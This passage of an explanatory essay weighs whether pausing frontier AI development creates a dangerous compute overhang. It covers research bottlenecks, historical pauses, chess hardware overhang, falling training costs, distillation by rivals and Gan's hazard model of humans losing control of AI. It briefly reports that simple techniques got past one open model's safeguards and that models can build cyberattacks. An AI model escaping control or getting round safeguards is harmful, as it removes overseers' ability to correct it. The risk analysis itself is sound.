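The first version of Whitfill and Wu's model gave 2.58, which is easily high enough. The second version assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so experiments need more compute as models grow. It gave about zero, meaning that extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This especially weakens the second version, because a fixed ratio there amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

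Davidson had already argued against strong bottlenecks in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates for American manufacturing imply that unlimited AI labour on today's compute could make algorithms improve only about six times faster. Other economic estimates put the limit between 2 and 100 times. He thinks the low figures are implausible for AI research because they come from settings where the number of workers per machine varied by perhaps a factor of two, and an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. The estimates also assume that added workers have the same ability as existing ones, so they omit the effect of workers becoming smarter during an explosion.

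Davidson also gives a good reason to doubt that researchers need very large experiments. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. In 2025, he gave a 10–40% chance that AI research would raise effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

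AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. They expected experiments to remain a constraint and stressed how unsure they were.

Bottlenecks are a reason to doubt an explosion on today's hardware, but they make a hardware backlog more worrying. In the formula behind Davidson's ceilings, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If the ceiling is now six times today's speed, 18 times as much compute would raise it to about 100 times today's speed, ignoring any loss from working in parallel. A halt that lets chips accumulate could therefore allow an explosion that a shortage of compute would have prevented. Davidson makes the same point about Plan A.

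In the AI Futures Project's simulations for *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI that arrives earlier tends to take off faster. Some takeoffs last a few months, while others fizzle out until more compute arrives. The correlation exists mainly because some assumptions, such as AI being very good at research, both bring AI sooner and speed up what follows. It compares different possible worlds, so it doesn't show whether a delay would make takeoff faster or slower in any one of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, wasn't sure the correlation was right. Part of him expected late takeoffs to be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute would have piled up and the first methods to succeed would use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement.

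### Pauses in other technologies

If backlogs usually caused jumps, history should contain examples. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries on the cost and production of various technologies. He found no good example of a technology that followed a clear trend, was interrupted from outside, and then grew rapidly back to the trend because an important input had improved in the meantime.

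The land speed record came closest. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963, a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose quickly for two years. They didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed. Heninger points out that few people put much money into the record. In a more valuable field, somebody might have used a jet engine earlier and made the rise more gradual.

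The bandwidth of optical cables matches the expected shape even better, with a pause and then a full return to trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three separate improvements at once. It therefore arrived late and brought a larger gain. This resembles a delay in AI caused by a missing insight more than one caused by a government ban.

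The United States banned alcohol and then completely reversed the ban. Industrial methods improved a great deal during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, so alcohol might have been cheaper to produce once the ban ended. Heninger couldn't find usable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that prices had collapsed. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* on LessWrong, he accepted that the US navy between the world wars might have shown a similar effect. He gave this example little weight because the other great powers' navies did not show it, and because the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

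Heninger suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Temporary rules tend to last, and when a ban does end, other restrictions often replace it. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists lifted it the next year but adopted strict guidelines, some of which remain. Bans also drive away investors, who may return quickly, and skilled workers, who may not if they have changed careers.

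The search is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. A graph tests the idea only if something outside the technology interrupted progress, the inputs kept improving, and the interruption then ended completely. Heninger's examples suggest that very few graphs meet all three conditions. The land speed record meets them reasonably well, and it shows a jump.

A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog argued that progress in other technologies mostly depends on research into the technology itself, which a ban stops. AI progress may instead be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not frontier development continues. Nuclear power illustrates the difference. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, before stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope looser rules could cut costs tenfold, to their 1960s level, but they don't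 expect the million-fold fall that extending the old trend to the present would imply. Builders learned to make reactors cheaper by building them, and no separate industry was doing that learning for them. Chip makers, by contrast, improve AI's main input even when nobody is training a larger model.

History therefore gives a good reason not to assume a full catch-up, especially after a long ban that breaks up research teams. It is much less informative about a short cap under which companies keep their researchers and chips.

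### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess offers a direct measurement of unused hardware. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested how well a modern program could have played on the computers of that time. It used 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, a leading program released in 2016, and slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level with the power of an ordinary desktop PC from 1994. The paper estimated that the overhang was slightly more than ten years at its largest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

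*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the estimate with more direct measurements of computer speed and moved the date to 1997. Home computers running the programs of their own time didn't reach Kasparov's level until around 2006. The gap is still about ten years, though the author thought the first version of the graph had shown closer to 15.

For a decade, people owned computers that could have beaten the world chess champion if anyone had known how to program them. Yudkowsky described this kind of overhang in 2008, but in chess it didn't cause a large jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found fairly steady improvement in the best programs' ratings, with no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and came partly from new hardware in the competition. The gains were gradual because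 programmers found the better methods one at a time. AI that did years of research in a few weeks could turn a similar backlog into capability much faster.

The test measures new methods on old hardware. A cap or a halt to software would instead leave developers with old methods and much better hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* searched a large public rating list for results for old engines on much better hardware and found none.

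The data from the 2021 experiment give some idea of the answer, because they show how one chess program, Stockfish, improves with more compute. When Stockfish examined relatively few positions per move, a 16-fold increase in that number raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by about 900 points, enough to score 99% against the slower version. When it already examined many, a 16-fold increase added only about 100 points, enough to score 64%.

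An 18× hardware backlog could thus add a lot of capability or very little, depending on where a system is on its performance curve when it gets the extra compute. We can't tell from chess which applies to AI, because Stockfish 8 used the compute to search for moves, while a developer would use much of it to train a new model. Chess programs that rely on neural networks, which are closer to today's AI, also performed worse on slow hardware. Larger training runs have long produced better models, which suggests that AI has not yet reached the flat part of its curve.

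### Jumps that need no delay

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hurrying wouldn't prevent a jump in capability, because one could happen without any backlog. One reason they give in the If Anyone Builds It essay on hardware overhang is that intelligence probably has threshold effects, so a small improvement can matter enormously if it carries a system past a certain level. They think such an AI might find more efficient algorithms, and there is plenty of room for improvement, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city while a human runs on about 100 watts.

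If they are right, developing advanced AI early doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, but a backlog could still make a capability threshold harder to handle. Suppose developers normally release two generations of models a year and compute grows fivefold a year. Each generation then uses a little over twice as much compute as the last, so the first system past a threshold is likely to be only slightly past it. If the first model after a cap used 18 times as much compute as the one before, it could be much further past the threshold.

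Their other reason is that the chips used for training can run many copies of the model afterwards. A reader of AI Impacts guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on eight. If so, the training chips could have run about 1,250 copies on the day training finished, without any delay or additional chips.

The same reader estimates that this gap widens as models grow. A model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. The number of copies that the training chips can run therefore rises with the square root of the training compute. A training run with 18 times the compute would allow about 4.2 times as many copies, or 5,300 instead of 1,250. These figures are rough, and models that reason at length before answering need more compute to run. But the figures suggest that a delay would enlarge an existing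 overhang by a moderate factor rather than create one.

The factor could be larger for models that stay the same size while people find more efficient ways to run them. At the 4.6× a year that Epoch AI measured, the world's capacity to run AI agents would grow almost a hundredfold in three years. A new model that needed no more compute per task than the old ones could then be deployed on a huge scale almost immediately. Stein-Perlman noted in a reply on the AI Impacts blog that a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) running lots of copies.

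## Estimating how many actors could build dangerous AI after a delay

Even without causing a jump in capabilities, a delay could add danger if more groups were able to build advanced AI by the time the delay ended. The number of additional groups would depend on how much such AI cost to build by then and how much latecomers could copy from the leaders.

### How capability spreads

Training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

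Latecomers can also use methods that others have found. Leading developers publish much less than they used to, but researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and outsiders can work out a good deal from the little that is public. Rivals also learn where to put their effort just from knowing that something works. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

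A developer can also train its model on the output of a stronger one, a practice loosely called distillation. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 model takes only about 4 billion tokens of text, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the general abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

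Some actors who could never build a dangerous model could still get one. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. Spies or criminals could also steal the weights of a closed model. In either case, nobody can take the model back afterwards.

### More actors, but also stronger leaders

Pilz and colleagues point out that cheaper training doesn't only help small developers. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets from spending *i* dollars as

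*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into calculations and improves as chips get cheaper, while *f*ₐ converts calculations into performance and improves with better algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvement also gives every developer a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

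Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on a training run and another spends $20 million, and the cost of a given capability falls 3.7-fold a year. After three years, the smaller developer can afford the model that the larger one can build today. By then, the larger developer's $1 billion buys a model that would cost about $52 billion today. If the larger developer has also raised its spending 3.5-fold a year, the recent rate at the frontier, its model would cost over $2 trillion at today's prices.

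Whether that is reassuring depends on the threat. If the main threat is that the most capable AI in the world escapes human control, the number of leading developers matters most. If it is AI that can do something specific, such as break into computers or design a virus, everyone who can build such an AI counts, however far ahead the leaders are.

Leaders can use their advantage for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for something a weaker model helped design. They also note that some dangerous abilities may need little compute. The first AlphaFold used about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A delay limited to the largest training runs would not cover models that use so little compute.

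Leaders also lose their advantage when further improvement stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody can be far ahead at this task. A legal cap or halt has a similar effect, because the leaders have to wait while costs keep falling for everyone else. But when the restriction ends, the developers with the most chips can pull ahead again with their next large training run.

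### What a billion-dollar capability costs later

If a capability costs $1 billion today and its cost falls threefold a year, it will cost about $4 million after five years ($1 billion ÷ 3⁵). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, collects similar estimates, roughly 3× to 4× a year, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Gundlach's group. These estimates cover only algorithms, and chips get cheaper too.

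The table multiplies three of the algorithmic estimates given earlier by the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar.

| Basis | Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, plus cheaper chips | 2.3× | $430 million | $78 million | $14 million |
| The simple example | 3× | $330 million | $37 million | $4 million |
| Tadepalli, plus cheaper chips | 3.7× | $270 million | $19 million | $1.4 million |
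| Epoch AI, plus cheaper chips | 15× | $67 million | $300,000 | $1,400 |

Only the largest technology companies, a few very well-funded AI developers and the governments of rich countries could pay $1 billion. Hundreds of companies and most governments could pay $20–80 million. Universities, wealthy individuals and large criminal groups could afford a few million dollars. OpenAI was not yet a rich company when it spent at least $4.6 million on the compute for GPT-3 in 2020.

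The $1,400 figure at the bottom right is unrealistic, because nobody has seen costs fall at that rate for five years, and progress on a fixed capability must slow down eventually. But over a year or less, followers have sometimes done even better than 15×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Its headline figure means the compute needed halves every two months.

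Individual models in Epoch AI's data show the same thing. In May 2025, a new version of DeepSeek's R1 matched the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then three months old, with about an eighth of the training compute. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, then less than six months old. It used about an eleventh of the compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. We can't attribute all of these savings to better algorithms, because followers may also have distilled stronger models. Anthropic has accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing so. A rate that depends on copying is a poor guide to how much compute a capability would take if nobody had built it yet.

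The price of the final training run also leaves out most of a newcomer's costs. Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from the leaders. Newcomers also need skilled engineers.

Costs may also fall more slowly for small developers. If most algorithmic progress has come from methods that work best at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a developer with little compute misses much of the benefit. The 2.3× and 3.7× rows are therefore a better guide than the last row for a capability that no one has yet reached.

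### How far behind the followers are now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends partly on how recently a model was released. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in early November, and it grew by a day every day after that.

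Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Both measures compare public models, so the true gap is larger if developers have stronger models they haven't released. Followers may also do better on well-known tests than in general use. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier forum analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of about 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones.

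The lag is longer for cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6–7 months before. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older models and put the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

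In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

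Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other evidence supports their concern. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. At that price, skill and intent are the main limits on how many people could do this.

This happened without any delay. It also happened faster than cheaper training alone would explain. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. At the growth rates used earlier (5× a year for training compute and 2.5× for algorithms), the effective compute of the leading models grows 12.5-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should therefore be

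ln 10 ÷ ln 12.5 = 0.91 years

behind, or about 11 months. If distillation reduced the compute a follower needed by a factor of three to five, the lag would drop to between three and six months, which is roughly what the public tests show. That doesn't prove distillation is the cause. If leading developers' algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI thinks, the lag would be seven months without any distillation. And on private tests, the followers were nearly as far behind as their compute would suggest.

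### What followers lose when the leader stops

If followers depend on the leader, a halt at the frontier gives them time to catch up, but the models and methods they copy stop improving. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing.

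Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts both effects into a model with one leading country and one follower. In its simplest form, the follower's monthly progress is

*a* + *δG*,

where *a* is its own research, *G* is its distance from the leader and *δ* is the fraction of that distance it closes each month by copying. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so there is less and less left to copy. In the end the follower has to rely almost entirely on its own research.

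The follower starts six months behind the leader. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, compared with six if it could keep its old pace.

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are inputs Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% is the amount of copying that makes the model fit them. None of these figures was measured, and the 81% is not evidence that catching up would take a year, because Gan assumed that it would.

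The result is also sensitive to the inputs. In the simple version of the model, let *u* be the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. Then

catch-up time ÷ initial lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

A 12-month catch-up after a six-month lag gives a copying share of about 80%. The share would be 45% if the catch-up took eight months and 94% if it took 18 months. Gan also varies how much the follower depends on the leader. If copying provides 41% of the follower's initial progress, it catches up in 7.6 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no need to copy catches up in 4.4 months.

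What happens after the follower catches up may matter more. In the main calibration, its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. It would reach the frozen frontier after a year and then move slowly beyond it. The leader would lose its advantage, but AI progress worldwide would also be much slower. A real halt would involve many followers, and once several had caught up, they could copy from one another.

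### Distillation and rented chips

American policy in 2026 has tried to reduce both terms in Gan's equation. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) that three US security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

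Chinese developers had also been renting computing power in other countries, which let them use advanced chips without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026) says that advanced AI chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to computing power abroad. Raschka's measurements came two weeks after the rule took effect, too soon to show any result.

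In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Slowing copying looks more effective, but mainly because the model assumes the follower copies so much. The comparison also ignores what each measure would cost and whether it would work. Leading developers can block suspicious accounts, but if they sell public access to a model, they will find it hard to stop rivals from collecting some of its answers. Epoch AI points out that developers could instead keep their best models private or limit them to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

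### Counting actors with and without a delay

Consider a dangerous capability that would cost $100 billion today, probably more than any developer has spent on one training run. Assume that leading developers now spend $3 billion on a run and increase this by 3.5× a year, while the cost of the capability falls by 3.7× a year. Without a delay, a leading developer could afford it after about 16 months, for $17 billion, when very few others could. Three years from now, it would cost about $2 billion.

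Now suppose that governments ban larger training runs for three years but let chip production and research continue. When the ban ends, the capability costs about $1.9 billion, the same as it would have without the ban, so the delay has not increased the number of actors who could afford it on that date. It has probably reduced the number who could use it, because no one has yet built a model for others to download, distil or steal. Without the delay, the capability would have existed for 20 months by then and, judging by current lags, somebody would probably have released an open-weight version.

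The delay does take away the first developer's head start. Everyone with $1.9 billion to spend can start on the same day, whereas without the delay one company would reach the capability first, while it still cost $17 billion. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the harm depends on the time between a leader discovering a dangerous capability and reckless or malicious actors getting it. Defenders with Mythos Preview used that time well. But in cybersecurity this gap has recently lasted only about four to seven months, so a delay could take away roughly that much time if the pattern held.

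The number of developers at the starting line would depend on the kind of delay:

| What continues during three years | Cost of a capability priced at $100 billion today | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither chips nor algorithms improve | $100 billion | Perhaps a few governments and the largest companies |
| Chips only | $30 billion | Slightly more of them |
| Chips and algorithms, at 2.3–3.7× a year | $2–8 billion | Perhaps ten to a few dozen companies and governments |
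| Chips and algorithms, at 15× a year | $30 million | Thousands |

The last column is a rough judgement, and fewer actors would have the chips and staff than the money. According to Epoch AI's data, at least six developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba) had reached GPT-5's score within nine months of its release in August 2025. So in ordinary competition, a new capability already spreads from one developer to about six in less than a year. In the third row, a delay would roughly double that number or multiply it several times, and the developers would reach the capability at the same time rather than one after another. In the last row, there would be too many actors to control, but that would soon be true without a delay too.

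In his criticism of Plan A, written for Forethought, Davidson worries that during a long pause, more and more companies and countries would gather enough compute and software for a fast intelligence explosion. He would prefer to limit hardware and let software improve, but admits that software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do. He therefore suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software that runs well only on the legitimate projects' hardware.

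### Is coordination easier early?

OpenAI also preferred short timelines because they seem "more amenable to coordination". Coordination is easier with fewer actors. Davidson describes how a third power would weaken Plan A, in which the United States and China each keep their data centres where the other could destroy them. If Europe caught up, it would have to put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then stop Europe on its own, and the United States could not prevent China and Europe from breaking the agreement together.

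If delay makes rivals more evenly matched, it also makes a pause harder to agree on, even if the number of rivals stays the same. In Gan's model, each country needs enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main calibration. At the assumed cost of monitoring, two countries with equal compute would not agree to a pause.

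Inspectors may also develop better methods over time, and governments may learn more about the danger. If monitoring cost half as much, Gan's equally equipped countries could reach an agreement after all. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already order American companies to slow down, but that preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective. But greater awareness doesn't guarantee tighter control. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open-weight models that summer and decided against it.

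Large data centres will remain easy to find. If renting an AI chip costs $2.50 an hour and a training run lasts 90 days, a $1 billion run needs about 185,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw roughly 260 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A $4 million run needs about 740 chips and one megawatt, so it could fit in an ordinary commercial building or go unnoticed among a cloud company's other customers. After a long delay, inspectors could therefore still watch whoever was training the largest models, but they would have little chance of finding everyone who was repeating what the leaders had done five years earlier.

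So the coordination claim is fairly strong for abilities that are dangerous at a fixed level and weaker for the frontier. Even where it is strong, having few actors is a reason to make an agreement early rather than to build AGI early, because the same few companies and governments could agree on a delay now.

OpenAI's preference makes more sense if governments will act only after they have seen very powerful AI. With short timelines, governments would see this alarming evidence while few actors could build such a system. But the developer would have to keep the model secure, and governments would have to act within months. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a company in another country published the weights of a model with similar abilities.

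## Weighing the added dangers against the time gained

OpenAI's preference for short timelines also depends on how much time is worth at different stages. Delay gives people more months before powerful AI exists, but if a compute overhang then speeds up progress, they have fewer months with powerful AI before it far exceeds human ability. Delay does harm on balance only if losing those later months, together with any danger from proliferation, matters more than gaining the earlier ones.

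### Why months near the end might be worth more

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post, makes the fullest case for this. Its two authors tried to reconstruct the reasoning of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the case. OpenAI claims that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon, and they add that time during takeoff does more good than time before it.

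Safety researchers learn a great deal from experiments on very powerful systems. They may also use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, which works best if the next one isn't too much more capable. Governments usually regulate things they have already seen, and then need time to draft and pass rules. The public learns to use AI well and to guard against its harms by living with it.

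The post concludes that a leading developer might make the world safer by using up spare compute now, even though that would bring AGI closer. This looks best if it speeds up timelines only moderately or makes takeoff much longer. Releasing powerful models might also be safer than holding them back, because a rival would probably release something similar later, and the public would then face a bigger jump in capability.

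The point about safety research is the most convincing. One reader of the post guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for this work as time beforehand, and recalled that the field had seemed stuck before GPT-3.5. But researchers would still have existing models during a pause, and these are much stronger than the ones available when the post appeared, when GPT-5 was still hypothetical. Under a cap, researchers could keep studying them for years, though they would lack experience with stronger models. The case for hurrying is stronger if the worst dangers come from abilities that only models above the cap have.

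The point about regulation is weaker because a law can take years to pass, and a takeoff lasting a year or two might be over before then.

### How much time a backlog can take away

The extra time is the first-order effect of a delay, and any change in the speed of later progress is a second-order effect. The essay that doubted whether chip supply would hold up during a pause also made a more basic objection. It argued that second-order effects sometimes outweigh first-order ones, but that anyone who thinks so in a particular case should have to show it.

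According to the essay, a backlog takes away useful time with advanced models only if developers use it up faster than they would have covered the same ground anyway. People who worry about overhang often expect even a slow takeoff to last only a couple of years, so on their view much time would be lost only if developers used up the backlog within months, or a year at most. The essay also concedes that the less likely powerful AI is to arrive within three years, the less a three-year pause gains.

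A simple inequality puts the two effects together. Suppose a delay adds *D* months before takeoff and shortens takeoff by *s* months, and that a month during takeoff is worth *v* months before it. The delay is worthwhile if

*D* > *v* × *s*.

Another reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a pause effectively gains six months now and loses three months later. The pause is worthwhile if *v*, the value of a later month relative to a month now, is less than 2. If *v* is 10, the three months lost are equivalent to 30 months now.

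The earlier estimates for a three-year delay are less discouraging. In ordinary development, an 18-fold hardware backlog let developers cover in a year what would normally take nearly 22 months. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the same backlog shortened one year to seven weeks. In both cases *s* is about 10, so the delay is worthwhile unless a late month is worth more than about three and a half early ones. It does harm if a late month is worth ten early ones, as the first reader guessed, and clearly helps if a late month is worth two.

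If takeoff would have lasted a year, the backlog from a ten-year delay can shorten it by at most 12 months, and each lost month would have to be worth more than ten months of added preparation for the delay to do more harm than good. But not all months are equally valuable. The tenth year of preparation is probably worth less than the first, and cutting a takeoff from seven weeks to a day could be disastrous even though it removes less than two months. The inequality is most useful for moderate delays that leave some of the takeoff intact.

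### What a pause does if safety research achieves nothing

People usually attribute the benefit of a delay to safety research and other preparation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also calculates the effect of a pause if safety research achieves nothing. In its main scenario, an early pause still reduces the danger.

Gan describes danger as a hazard, the chance per month that humans permanently lose control of AI, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over every month gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

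1 − e^(−*H*).

Gan takes a 75% probability of catastrophe without a pause from the AI Futures Project. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

The hazard has two parts, a distinction that goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from having an AI system of a given ability in use. It accumulates over time because each month gives the system more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system with unknown properties. In Gan's model, step hazard depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes. A pause temporarily stops step hazard, but state hazard continues to accumulate.

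Gan's takeoff period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work, which is roughly where other writers' takeoff begins. Without a pause, it lasts 18 months. State hazard and step hazard contribute equally, and the stronger models are much more dangerous. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

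Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a 12-month pause. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the developer resumes at twice its old speed. The developer then passes through the most dangerous levels of capability faster than it would have without the pause, and replaces each model sooner.

In words, the equation is

change in cumulative hazard = hazard added while waiting − hazard saved by going faster afterwards.

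In symbols, it is

Δ*H* = δ × *h*(*F*ₚ) − ∫ *h*(*F*) × *t*₀′(*F*) × *s*(*F*) d*F*.

Here δ is the length of the pause in months. *F* is capability, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and *F*ₚ is the level at which the developer pauses. *h*(*F*) is the monthly state hazard at each level, and *t*₀′(*F*) is the time the developer would have spent there per unit of capability. The integral runs from *F*ₚ to 1. *s*(*F*) is the fraction of that time saved by the extra compute:

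*s*(*F*) = *C* ÷ (e^(γ*t*₀(*F*)) + *C*), with *C* = e^(γ*z*) × (e^(γδ) − 1).

The pause starts in month *z*, *t*₀(*F*) is the month in which the developer would have reached level *F* without the pause, and γ is the rate at which growing compute speeds up research. Step hazard doesn't appear because the developer climbs through the same levels with or without the pause.

For a 12-month pause at the very start, the calculation goes as follows.

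1. The first model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282.
2. *C* is 1, so the developer saves half of its time at the first level. The saving falls to 26% at the last level, because the developer has by then made up much of the delay. It finishes 5.2 months late rather than 12.
3. Added up over all levels, the time saved removes 0.201 of cumulative hazard.
4. The net change is 0.0282 − 0.201, or about −0.173. Cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 70.3%, or by about 4.7 percentage points.

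The pause lowers the risk because it happens while AI is relatively harmless. By month 12.8, the developer is only about a third of the way up the capability scale, but the current model is already about ten times as dangerous per month as the first one. A 12-month pause that starts then adds as much hazard as it removes, and one that starts later raises the risk. If reaching the top of the scale would have taken 36 months without a pause, pausing at the start lowers the probability by only 2.3 percentage points, and a pause breaks even if it starts in month 30.

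The result also depends on the later models being much more dangerous than the early ones. If every model instead had the same state hazard, with the same total over the 18 months, finishing 5.2 months late would add 0.20 to the cumulative hazard and raise the probability of catastrophe to almost 80%. If compute didn't grow during the pause, the saving would disappear too, and waiting would only add danger.

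Gan's calculation leaves out rivals, so any harm from proliferation would add to the danger it estimates. It also ends when AI passes the top human experts, because it assumes that an AI still under control then could help keep its successors safe. OpenAI's worry about a compute overhang mainly concerns what happens after that. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that going faster after a pause always adds danger, but it provides little evidence about a jump from human-level AI to something far stronger.

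### When going faster is itself dangerous

Step hazard cancels out of the equation only if it is proportional to speed. In that case, a developer that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard each month, but for half as many months. Gan acknowledges that catching up after a pause could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, and cites the January 2026 version of a paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

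In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let this hazard vary with speed raised to a power, ζ. Covering a given distance takes time in inverse proportion to speed, so the total over that distance varies with

speed^(ζ − 1).

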